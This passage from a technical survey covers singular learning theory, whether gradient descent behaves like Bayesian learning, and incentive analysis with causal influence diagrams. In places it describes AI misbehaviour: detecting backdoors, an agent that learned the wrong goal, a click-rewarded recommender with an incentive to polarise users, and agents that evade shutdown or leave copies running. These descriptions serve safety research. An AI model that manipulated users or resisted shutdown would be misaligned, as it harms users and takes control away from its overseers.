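Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries using only the coefficient, so the match with the formation of induction heads, which other researchers had already described, is evidence that the coefficient tracks something important. Runs with different random seeds had similar stages. But Hoogland and colleagues explained the stages only after finding them. Singular learning theory had not predicted which skills would appear or in what order, and anyone who searches through many measures will probably find one that changes during any long stretch of training. They call for further work on whether changes in the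 coefficient cause changes in structure.

The coefficient also fell during LM3 and during two stages of training in a second, smaller model trained on regression problems. In the standard account of Bayesian learning, a model moves to more complex solutions as it sees more data. A fall in the coefficient at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is an open problem. In the regression model, many weights in the last normalisation layer shrank to zero during these stages, which may account for part of the fall. That model also became worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones.

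The coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable values by choosing a strong enough pull γ. Computing the whole curve for the language model took about 200 GPU-hours, though later runs with fewer sampling chains took about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips.

### Following single attention heads

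*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced a refined coefficient for a single component, because a coefficient for the entire network cannot show which part is changing. To estimate it for one attention head, the sampler varies that head's weights and holds all others fixed. Researchers can also measure the loss on one kind of text, such as code, to see how much of the head's complexity relates to that kind of text.

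Wang and colleagues applied this to the 16 heads of the same two-layer model. They grouped the heads by the shape of their curves over training, and the groups matched a separate classification based on what each head did. Heads with simple functions, such as induction, ended training with low coefficients. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent.

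Code contains many repeated names, so Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that induction heads would have higher coefficients on code than on ordinary text. They also correctly predicted that heads specialised in multigrams that are rare in code would have lower coefficients on code. The two induction heads had almost equal coefficients on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. When the researchers disabled each head in turn, the examples on which performance fell most without this head did contain more punctuation and special characters.

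Wang and colleagues also used the refined coefficient to find a circuit that nobody had described. They measured each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams. Late in training, the values fell for the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because these heads were still involved in predicting multigrams. They guessed that the heads were shifting from predicting simple patterns to supporting heads in the second layer. To test this, they disrupted the signal from the first-layer heads to a second-layer head that matches brackets. The disruption began to harm predictions of nested brackets at about the expected point in training. This is stronger evidence than the match between curves and head types, because it comes from an intervention that does not depend on the estimated coefficients.

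Wang and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of any estimate in a transformer, but they think an attention head with a higher estimate probably has a higher true coefficient.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no correct outputs to predict, so Watanabe's theorem does not apply to it directly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. It gives each policy a weight proportional to e^(−n × estimated regret), where n is the number of recorded episodes. Most of these episodes may come from earlier versions of the agent, so the estimate reweights each one by how likely the policy being weighted would be to produce it.

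The main theorem is a version of the free-energy formula in which regret replaces loss and λ describes the shape of the regret. A simple policy with high regret can therefore dominate when n is small and be replaced by a more complex policy with lower regret as n grows. The researchers predicted the same shift in ordinary reinforcement learning, although the theorem does not cover it.

They tested the prediction with an agent that had to find a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the grid in the other episodes. The agent first moved up and left at random. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret dropped sharply and the estimated coefficient rose.

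The middle policy resembles the agent that learned to move right instead of fetching the coin. It earns a good deal of reward while mostly pursuing the wrong target, and a developer who stopped training at that stage would deploy it. The prediction, however, covered only the direction of change, not when the transitions would occur or which policies would appear between them.

### Influence as a covariance

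The same samples can estimate how training examples affect a model. In a posterior, each example's loss ℓᵢ counts with weight 1. If that weight rises slightly, settings with a high ℓᵢ become less probable. The average of any output f over the posterior then changes at the rate

−Cov(ℓᵢ, f),

where the covariance measures how ℓᵢ and f vary together across the sampled settings. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* uses this quantity in place of the classical influence formula and estimates it with SGLD.

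In the earlier example of the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the posterior for the mean is a normal distribution centred on 4 with variance ¼. The covariance between the loss on the observation 10 and the mean is −6 × ¼ = −1.5, so the Bayesian influence is 1.5. Deleting the 10 should therefore lower the mean by 1.5, as the classical formula also predicts.

The two methods agree in any regular model with enough data. The posterior is then close to a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹/n, where H is the Hessian, and ℓᵢ and f are nearly linear over the small region where the posterior concentrates. The covariance between ℓᵢ and f becomes ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ/n, which is the classical formula for an example of weight 1/n. When the posterior includes the pull towards the trained weights, (nH + γI)⁻¹ replaces H⁻¹/n, which is the same as damping.

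In a singular model, the Hessian has no inverse, but the covariance exists and includes curvature effects that the classical formula omits. The result can still depend on γ, because only the pull limits how far the sampler moves along a flat direction.

The method avoids computing a gradient for each training example, but it needs the loss of every candidate example at every sampled setting. With 1,000 samples and a million candidate texts, that means a billion evaluations, so the method suits short lists of candidates better than entire corpora. Sampling error also limits its accuracy. With 1,000 independent samples, a correlation below about 0.03 is hard to distinguish from zero, and successive SGLD samples are not independent. A single text among millions probably produces a much smaller correlation. The method did not work well on Pythia-2.8B.

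*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the method to track how influence changes during training. For language models, it replaces the covariance with a correlation, which was more stable across checkpoints. The method can also score texts the model has not yet been trained on, because the sampler requires only their losses.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies Bayesian influence functions to detecting when a model reaches its answer by an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks normal. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. If two inputs rely on the same weights, disturbing those weights should tend to change their losses together. Weak covariance between an input's loss and the losses of ordinary inputs can therefore be a warning sign, although a rare but harmless input might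 also produce it.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility is the same kind of covariance, but the output f describes one component of the network, usually by measuring how much the loss rises when that component's weights change. The susceptibility estimates how the component would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data. Each token in context has one susceptibility for every attention head.

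*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) calculated these lists for 780,000 tokens in context, using the open language model Pythia-14M. It grouped tokens with similar lists and found 510 clusters. Some clusters separate different uses of the same symbol. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italic text fall in different clusters. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same function, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject.

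Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They also checked 30 random clusters and found that in most of them a single theme described over 90% of the examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into a small number of active features. The comparison used features from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M.

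Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by showing that a token's susceptibilities are a sum of the model's responses to underlying patterns in the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. This account predicts that clusters will exist, but the researchers identified what each cluster meant only after finding it.

The clusters from Pythia-14M also remained coherent when the researchers recalculated the susceptibilities in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. A direct search of the larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, possibly because sampling is harder in models with more parameters. Gordon and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated the method on frontier models.

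### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities describe how a change in data affects a network's structure, a developer could work backwards from the structure they want. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, so that a small change dh in the data produces a change dμ = χ dh in the measured structure. To produce a chosen change, they use the pseudoinverse χ⁺, which gives the smallest adjustment to the data that comes closest to the target:

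dh = χ⁺ dμ.

Wang and Murfet first used this to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model. From the susceptibilities, they identified a set of tokens linked to the circuit, many of them in repeated phrases. They then trained new models in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models for each weighting. At zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At two and four, they formed earlier, and models at four often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The effects were in the predicted direction, but anyone who knew what induction heads do might have guessed that removing repeated phrases would prevent them.

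In a second, more severe test of the theory, small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting each type of bracket. Wang and Murfet then tested the models on the omitted strings to find out which rule each had learned. A score near 1 means nesting and a score near 0 means counting.

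They measured how training examples affected the local learning coefficient of each solution. Because a Bayesian learner prefers the lower coefficient when losses are equal, they designed two kinds of extra examples to raise the coefficient of one solution or the other, and trained 100 models on each dataset:

| Training data | Rule the change should favour | Average score on the omitted strings |
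|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings added | Counting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings added | Nesting | 0.497 |

Both rules reject all of the added strings, so the new examples did not directly indicate which rule was right. The results nevertheless moved in the predicted direction both times. The explanation was correct only for the almost nested strings, which raised the nesting solution's coefficient and left the counting solution's nearly unchanged. The almost equal strings should have raised the counting solution's coefficient, but they lowered both coefficients, the nesting solution's by more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a first-order prediction.

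Alignment researchers want this kind of control because the unwanted rule would pass every test drawn from the training distribution. However, none of these studies reports changing how a deployed model was trained. The bracket experiment also started from 30 trained models that ranged from one rule to the other, and Wang and Murfet already knew how to tell the rules apart. A company training a large model would rarely have already trained models that show both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour.

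## Whether a Bayesian theory describes networks trained by gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe a posterior over all parameter settings, whereas SGD holds one setting at a time. The theorems describe what changes as the number of examples, n, grows, but training progresses by taking more steps, often over the same data. Large language models see most of their text only once or a few times, so steps and examples increase together, but SGD still follows a single path. As n grows, a posterior can shift its weight from one region to a distant one, while SGD has to get there step by step and may be blocked by an area of high loss in between.

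### Noisy steps as samples from a posterior

One argument for applying the theory anyway relies on the noise in SGD. Near a minimum, the gradient pulls the parameters toward it while the random choice of batches pushes them away, so over time they settle into a distribution. Smith and Le, in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), point out that if the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, this distribution would be proportional to e^(−C/T). Here C is the total loss and T is a temperature that depends on the step size and batch size, and when T = 1 the distribution is the posterior.

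Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out how to choose the step size so that SGD approximately samples from the Bayesian posterior. They assume normally distributed gradient noise with constant covariance, steps small enough to treat as continuous motion, and a quadratic loss that curves upwards in every direction. For one parameter with curvature A, step size ε, batches of S examples and noise variance V, SGD settles into a normal distribution with variance εV/(2SA). The posterior for N examples has variance 1/(NA), so the two variances match when ε = 2S/(NV). With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and V = 1, the matching step size is 0.004.

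The assumption about curvature excludes singular models. In a flat direction A is zero and both variances become infinite, but SGD need not spread out in that direction. Suppose the network y = a·b·x learns from examples that all satisfy y = x. Every example's gradient is zero on the hyperbola ab = 1, so SGD has no noise there and stops where it first reaches the curve, while the posterior spreads along it.

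Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to extend the argument to singular models. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that SGD settles locally into a posterior adjusted for how easily SGD can move through each region. They trained many small networks on a two-dimensional classification problem and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD ended up in one cluster more often than an approximate posterior predicted, but after the adjustment the two distributions nearly matched. However, the adjustment contains a free length scale, which they fitted to the SGD results.

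Another of their tests provides little evidence about λ. The theory predicts that a number describing how fast SGD spreads never exceeds λ, and this held for all six language and vision models they list. But they calculate that number by measuring the exponent with which the weights' drift grows over time, then multiplying it by 2λ. λ therefore cancels from the comparison, and the prediction holds whenever the exponent is at most 1/2, meaning that the weights drift no faster than an ordinary random walk.

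*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared SGD with a Bayesian posterior over functions instead of parameters. The paper estimated how often SGD found each function that fits the training data, and how probable that function was under a posterior restricted to zero training error. The two probabilities roughly agreed, while batch size and the choice of optimiser had secondary effects. This is good evidence that SGD often behaves like a Bayesian sampler in small networks. The comparison doesn't test the role of λ, because a function can have high posterior probability for many reasons.

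### Gradient descent as an approximate Bayesian update

*The Bayesian Learning Rule* (Khan and Rue, 2021) connects Bayesian inference and gradient descent algebraically. It starts from a Bayesian objective, which is to find a distribution over parameters that has a low average loss but stays as spread out as possible. If the distribution must be a Gaussian of fixed width, the objective can be optimised by moving the Gaussian's centre by gradient descent on the loss averaged over the Gaussian. Replacing that average with the loss at the centre gives ordinary gradient descent. Letting the width adapt leads to Newton's method, and other choices of distribution and approximation lead to many of the optimisers used in deep learning.

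Levine cites this derivation as a sign that Bayesian learning and SGD are closer than they appear. However, the last replacement discards information about the shape of the loss around the current point, and λ is a measure of that shape. For example, the loss w⁴ has a slope of 0.004 at w = 0.1, but averaging the loss over a Gaussian of variance 1 centered there gives a slope of 1.204, about 300 times as large. A Gaussian of fixed width also cannot spread along a curve of perfect solutions. Khan and Rue do not claim that the algorithms work well because they have a Bayesian derivation, and the derivation gives no reason to expect SGD's final solutions to follow the posterior.

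### A theorem about motion among perfect solutions

A mathematical result from August 2026 gave the most direct support so far for the idea that a training process could favor small λ. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with added random noise, as in SGLD, in the limit of very small steps. The process starts at a point where the loss is zero and stays close to the set of all such points.

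Suppose the loss is a⁴b², so that every point on either axis is a perfect solution. The loss rises as b² away from the a-axis, which gives λ = ½, and as a⁴ away from the b-axis, which gives λ = ¼. A process on the a-axis wobbles sideways in a valley that widens towards the origin. The gradient, averaged over these wobbles, pushes the process towards the origin with strength 2/a, which is 2 at a = 1 and 200 at a = 0.01. The process reaches the origin, moves onto the b-axis and never returns. It is also pulled towards the origin along the b-axis, with strength 1/(2b), but this pull is too weak to trap it at the origin. If the loss is (ab)² instead, both axes have λ = ½, and the process stops at the origin, which has the highest multiplicity.

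Larsson's calculation for this example is heuristic, but the theorem covers any analytic loss. It divides the perfect solutions into pieces, each with a constant λ and multiplicity, and derives a limiting random motion along each piece. Within the region under study, the motion can leave a piece only by reaching a more singular one. This suggests that the process moves through more and more singular pieces until it reaches the most singular one it can get to without leaving the set of perfect solutions. Larsson has not yet proved that the noisy process converges to this motion, or shown how the motions on different pieces join up.

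The pull towards small λ therefore does not require a posterior or any new data. Its relevance to actual training is harder to judge:

- The noise has equal strength in every direction and at every point. SGD's noise depends on the data and can disappear at a perfect fit, as it does for y = a·b·x.
- The steps are vanishingly small. With step size η, one unit of time in the theorem corresponds to about 1/η² steps, or a million steps for η = 0.001.
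- The loss must be analytic, which excludes ReLU networks.
- The loss is the one on a fixed training set. A network that has memorised its data also has zero training loss, so a pull towards small λ on this loss could lead to worse predictions on new data.

### Polygons in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) compares Bayesian learning with gradient descent on a network small enough to analyse. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. It gives each input it represents a direction in the plane, and these directions tend to form a regular polygon. A pentagon, which leaves out one input, has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon, which represents all six, has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048.

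The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. This is a success for the theory, since the formula is only guaranteed to hold when the number of examples is very large.

They then trained the same network by SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the loss values of the same family of polygons, and the estimated coefficient generally rose as the loss fell. But they never saw SGD move from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though hexagons have higher posterior probability at that sample size. They suggest that the pentagon and hexagon regions may be far apart or have a barrier between them.

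Chen and colleagues say that neither kind of transition has to imply the other. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that when SGD jumps between two solutions, the posterior also switches between them at some sample size n. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the jumps they list, and is inconclusive for those two. A developer who relied on the hypothesis could know which jumps are possible, but not which ones will happen or when.

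Rising complexity during training also has explanations that don't involve a posterior. Levine describes Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's exact solution for linear networks with several layers. Starting from small weights, these networks learn the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and the loss falls in steps. The timing of the steps depends on the strength of the patterns and the size of the initial weights. At each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the usual definition of λ fails because some directions lower the loss. Levine lists it as an open problem whether a suitable replacement for λ rises at every step. A theory of training dynamics might therefore also predict the match between the estimated coefficient and the stages of a small transformer's training.

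### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Cullen and colleagues use the theory only to identify which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, and attribute the timing of the improvement to the dynamics of SGD.

Researchers trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 53, with 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds. Training accuracy soon reached its maximum. The estimated coefficient then rose to a peak and fell, while accuracy on new data rose sharply. The estimate used only the training data, so a developer could in principle use it to detect a change that training accuracy does not reveal.

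The result fits the idea that SGD drifts towards solutions with smaller λ, but Cullen and colleagues' formulas do not establish that the generalising solution has the smaller coefficient. For this network they give at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical generalising one, which is the opposite order. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the first is calculated as if the hidden layer's weights were frozen, and the second would be smaller if the trained network used fewer distinct hidden units. The evidence for the fall in λ therefore comes from the estimates.

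A simpler measure, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, followed almost the same curve as the coefficient λ until the networks had generalised, then rose while λ kept falling. The jump itself therefore gives no reason to prefer λ to ordinary curvature as an explanation. The final value of λ also grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width learned to add correctly, so its size is a poor guide to how complicated the learned function is.

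### Skalse's critique

Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalise, because a small λ need not mean a simple function. Whether it does depends on the map from parameters to functions, which the general theorems barely cover. Skalse, who helped compare SGD with the posterior in 2020, does not object to treating SGD as Bayesian.

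Skalse's example is a model of fourth-degree polynomials with 15 parameters. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the most redundant parameters, so the model will prefer it to simpler functions that fit equally well. The example doesn't work as described, because a squared product has λ = ½ however many factors it contains. If the data determine all five terms, every polynomial has λ = 5/2. But the general point is correct, as Lau and colleagues show with a one-parameter model in which a random lookup table has a smaller coefficient than the identity function.

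In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a particular model, and was never meant to measure simplicity in the abstract. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. Murfet agreed that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on real data, and that some introductions to the theory had given readers the wrong impression. The theory does reduce this second question to why λ is small for neural networks on natural data, which Skalse accepted as a relevant step.

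Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that λ already depends on the map from parameters to functions. This is true of λ's value in any given model, so Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the map is too strong. The values known for small networks also suggest an answer to Murfet's second question, since a wide tanh network has a tiny λ when the correct output is always zero. Another commenter generalised this, arguing that if a small network generated the data, a larger one has spare units and therefore a smaller λ. The argument still assumes that small networks describe the world well.

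Skalse also objects that the theorems concern unlimited data, where classical theory already guarantees good predictions. This is only partly fair, because Watanabe's λ/n gives the rate at which predictions improve with more data, and classical bounds based on the number of parameters are uninformative for networks large enough to fit random labels. Finite data is still a concern, however, and Dmitry Vaintrob warns in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the error in Watanabe's approximation could be enormous for models with many parameters. Murfet considers this an empirical question and cites the polygon experiment, but nobody has done a comparable check for a large language model.

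Skalse, usually the critic of the Bayesian theory, defends it as a description of SGD, while Murfet, usually its defender, suspects that SGD differs from Bayesian learning more than Skalse believes. Vaintrob points to networks that sometimes memorise modular addition instead of learning the rule. Skalse answers that a Bayesian sampler would also sometimes reach the memorising solution, and asks whether SGD does so more often than the posterior predicts.

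### An experiment to separate the accounts

Counting the parameter settings that fit the data could settle part of this dispute. Skalse's preferred explanation, which *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) also defends, is that simple functions occupy far more of the parameter space than complex ones, and SGD picks almost uniformly among the parameters that fit the data. This explanation differs from the λ account when two rules both fit every training example, as nesting and counting did in the bracket task.

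Researchers would train thousands of small networks with smooth activations, count how many learn each rule, and repeat this with more examples of the same ambiguous kind and with different step sizes. If A has the smaller coefficient, the accounts predict different changes in the log-odds of finding A:

| Account | When n grows | When the step size η shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| SGD samples the posterior | Rise by λ_B − λ_A per unit of log n | No change |
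| SGD behaves like Larsson's process | No change | Rise by λ_B − λ_A per unit of log(1/η) |
| SGD picks uniformly among perfect fits | No change | No change |

If the coefficients differ by 1, the first account predicts that doubling the data will double the odds of A. If they differed by much more, nearly every network would end up with A, and too few would be left with the alternative to measure the odds. The runs would also have to continue until the proportions stopped changing, because otherwise the result could reflect only where the networks started.

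## Incentive analysis from influence diagrams and causal graphs

Incentive analysis examines an agent's task without modelling how the agent is trained, whereas singular learning theory tries to predict which of several solutions training will find. Researchers draw the task as a graph and work out what any agent that performed it optimally would have an incentive to know, respond to or control. For example, if a recommender system is rewarded for clicks, developers can use the graph to check, before training the system, whether it might get more reward by changing its users' opinions.

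### From advising people to predicting machines

Decision analysis studies how to choose well under uncertainty. In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of its founders, showed how to calculate the value of information. In the garden where it rains one day in four, suppose green grass is worth 10 to the gardener and running the sprinkler costs 4. Without a forecast, the best policy is to water every day, which earns 10 − 4 = 6. With a perfect forecast, the gardener waters only on dry days and earns 10 − ¾ × 4 = 7 on average. The forecast is therefore worth 1 per day, which is the most the gardener should pay for it.

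In work published in 1984, Ronald Howard and James Matheson drew decision problems as influence diagrams. Some nodes stand for uncertain facts, some for decisions and some for utilities, which are what the decision-maker cares about. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the decision-maker knows that fact when choosing.

The other arrows did not have to be causal, because a diagram could lead to a good decision without showing how each effect came about. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives an example in which a decision D is 0 or 1, a variable W copies D, and utility is W + D. D could be the decision to publish a provocative article, which earns one click by itself and another through the reader's anger, W. An analyst could leave out the arrow from anger to clicks and write utility as 2D. Publishing is the best choice in both diagrams, but only the one with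 the arrow shows that half the clicks come from making the reader angry.

Judea Pearl's causal models gave arrows the causal meaning they lacked in influence diagrams, since each arrow in his models predicts the effect of an intervention. The statistician Philip Dawid helped join the two traditions in 2002 by combining influence diagrams with structural equations. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch also helped in 2003 by extending influence diagrams to several agents. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of Pearl's theory of causation and game theory.

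In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) then used the diagrams to predict an AI agent's behavior rather than to advise a person. The same mathematics applies because the theorems cover any optimal decision-maker. But a human client supplies the beliefs and goals in the diagram and can correct mistakes, whereas the analyst has to supply an AI agent's beliefs and goals, and those of the trained system may differ.

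### Four incentives

In a causal influence diagram, an arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes, and every other arrow shows a causal effect. A structural causal influence model adds an equation for every node except the decision. The agent supplies the missing equation by choosing a policy, a rule for turning observations into decisions, which makes the model an ordinary structural causal model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these models to define four concepts for tasks with a single decision.

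A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. To check this on the graph, we need to know when one variable carries information about another. Information can flow against the arrows as well as along them. For example, rain causes wet grass, so wet grass is evidence of rain. Observing the middle node of a chain, or a common cause, blocks the flow. A common effect blocks the flow unless we observe it or one of its consequences. For example, once we know the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off is evidence that it rained. Two variables are d-separated given the observed nodes if every path between them is blocked.

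The forecast can have value of information because it is connected to the grass through the weather, while the newspaper's arrival can't because it affects only the gardener's decision. In a less obvious example from Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, a system sees a user's step count and recommends how many calories to eat. An estimate of walking distance based only on the step count would give the system no additional useful information.

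A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would change the decision. The gardener's decision responds to the forecast, and through it to the weather. For safety, developers want a shutdown command to have a response incentive.

Value of control is the gain from being able to set a variable. A gardener who could make it rain every day would earn 10 instead of 7, so control of the weather is worth 3. But the gardener can't affect the weather. An instrumental control incentive exists only where the agent can both influence a variable and gain by it. Formally, every optimal policy must satisfy, for some observations and some alternative decision d,

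E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the utility from following the policy, and U(X_d) is the utility if the agent acts the same way but X takes the value it would have had under d. Comparing the two isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through X.

Two of the graphical tests first remove arrows into the decision from observations that cannot help, such as the newspaper:

| Concept | The graph allows it for X exactly when |
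|---|---|
| Value of information | X is not d-separated from a utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
| Response incentive | After the removal, a directed path leads from X to the decision |
| Value of control | After the removal, a directed path leads from X to a utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility |

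Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever the equations and probabilities. It is complete if, whenever it doesn't rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it, so no sound test based only on the graph could rule out more incentives. Other researchers had already proved the test for value of information sound by 1998. A 1999 attempt to prove completeness used a slightly different test, which misses some useful observations.

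Even when a graph allows an incentive, a particular system with that graph may not have it. In the game where an agent learned to move right instead of fetching the coin, the graph allows a response incentive on the coin's position. But always moving right was also an optimal policy in training, so by the definition there was no response incentive.

One of the four concepts can also apply to a variable when another does not. In another example from *Agent Incentives*, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this hypothetical group, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and gender affects neither. Optimal predictions use the school, so they respond to race but not to gender. Race has no value of information, because it would not improve predictions that already use the school. If the university hides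 the school from the predictor, the response incentive on race disappears, but race now has value of information. A developer who later adds another input correlated with race could bring the unfairness back.

### A recommender that earns reward for clicks

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses posts for a user, using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Because a path leads from posts through opinions to clicks, the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

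Suppose the system chooses between a balanced feed and a polarising one, with these expected clicks per 100 posts:

| Feed | With the user's original opinions | With the opinions that the polarising feed produces |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 30 | 20 |
| Polarising | 25 | 45 |

The balanced feed leaves opinions as they were and gets 30 clicks. The polarising feed changes them and gets 45, so an optimal system chooses it. If the system showed the polarising feed but the user's opinions stayed the same, it would get only 25. The change in opinions therefore adds 20 clicks, which outweighs the 5 that the polarising feed loses directly. Epidemiologists call the 20 clicks a natural indirect effect.

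Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The balanced feed then earns 30 and the polarising feed 25, so the system chooses the balanced one. No path now leads from posts through changed opinions to the reward, so by soundness the system has no incentive to change the user's opinions, whatever the numbers are. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts the user will like. The company gets 15 fewer clicks per 100 posts as a result.

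The fix depends on how the click model is trained. If the company trained it on users who had already read weeks of polarising posts, the model might predict 45 clicks for the polarising feed, and the system would choose that feed again. The unchanged diagram would then no longer describe the system. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it alone.

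### Path-specific objectives, intent and shutdown

In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues generalised this fix. They described several safety problems as instrumental control incentives on "delicate" parts of the world, such as users' preferences or an agent's training data. A path-specific objective removes such an incentive by scoring each decision as if the delicate variable had not reacted to it. For the recommender, with opinions O and a default feed d₀, the score is

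E[clicks(d, O under d₀)],

which gives the same 30 and 25 as before. Carey reports that path-specific objectives reduced how often a recommender changed users' preferences in a toy model. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list other proposals that remove control incentives. In one of them, current-RF optimisation, an agent judges every plan by its present reward function, including plans that would alter that function.

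These objectives make an agent indifferent to the delicate variable but do not make it protect that variable. Suppose the polarising feed would earn 35 clicks even with the user's original opinions. A system with a path-specific objective would then choose it, and the user's opinions would change as a side effect. Carey's thesis defines a separate concept, the impact incentive, to include such side effects.

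An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable without intending to influence it. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner test for intent by asking whether the agent would act differently if its decision could not influence the variable. In the example above, a system rewarded for clicks would switch to the balanced feed if opinions were fixed, so it intended to change them. If the polarising feed earned 35 clicks with opinions fixed, the system would choose it whether or not it could change opinions. It would still gain 10 clicks from the change in opinions, so it would have an instrumental control incentive without the intention.

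Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception as an agent intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the agent does not itself believe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

Carey also applied the diagrams to shutdown. A shutdown button can fail because the agent ignores it, influences whether a person presses it, or leaves copies of itself running afterwards. Carey's "shutdown games" give three conditions that together guarantee the agent won't harm its overseer: the agent obeys, it is cautious enough that shutting down is safe, and the overseer is vigilant enough to order a shutdown when needed. Carey leaves open how to make an agent give overseers the information they need to be vigilant.

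### What robust agents must have learned

All these methods need a causal model of the agent's environment, which is often hard to obtain. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) argues that a capable enough agent must already have one.

Richens and Everitt illustrate the problem with a medical assistant trained on data in which people take painkillers when they feel ill. A new patient takes painkillers daily because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. An assistant that treats painkillers as a sign of some other disease would misdiagnose this patient. To adapt without retraining, it must have learned that the disease leads people to take painkillers, not the reverse.

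The theorem applies to an agent that is told how its environment has changed and makes optimal decisions after every "local" change, such as fixing a variable, shifting it or adding noise, and after every random mixture of such changes. Someone could reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's utility from its decisions alone, except in cases that require exact coincidences in the numbers.

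The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision switches. Suppose 20% of people have a disease, and the assistant must say "sick" or "healthy" without seeing any symptoms. Suppose also that with probability q everyone receives painkillers, and otherwise everyone catches the disease. If painkillers don't cause the disease, the chance that a patient is sick is 0.2q + (1 − q). This falls below one half when q passes 0.625, so an optimal assistant switches from "sick" to "healthy" at that point. It switches at the same point if we take painkillers away from everyone instead, which shows that it does not treat them as a cause.

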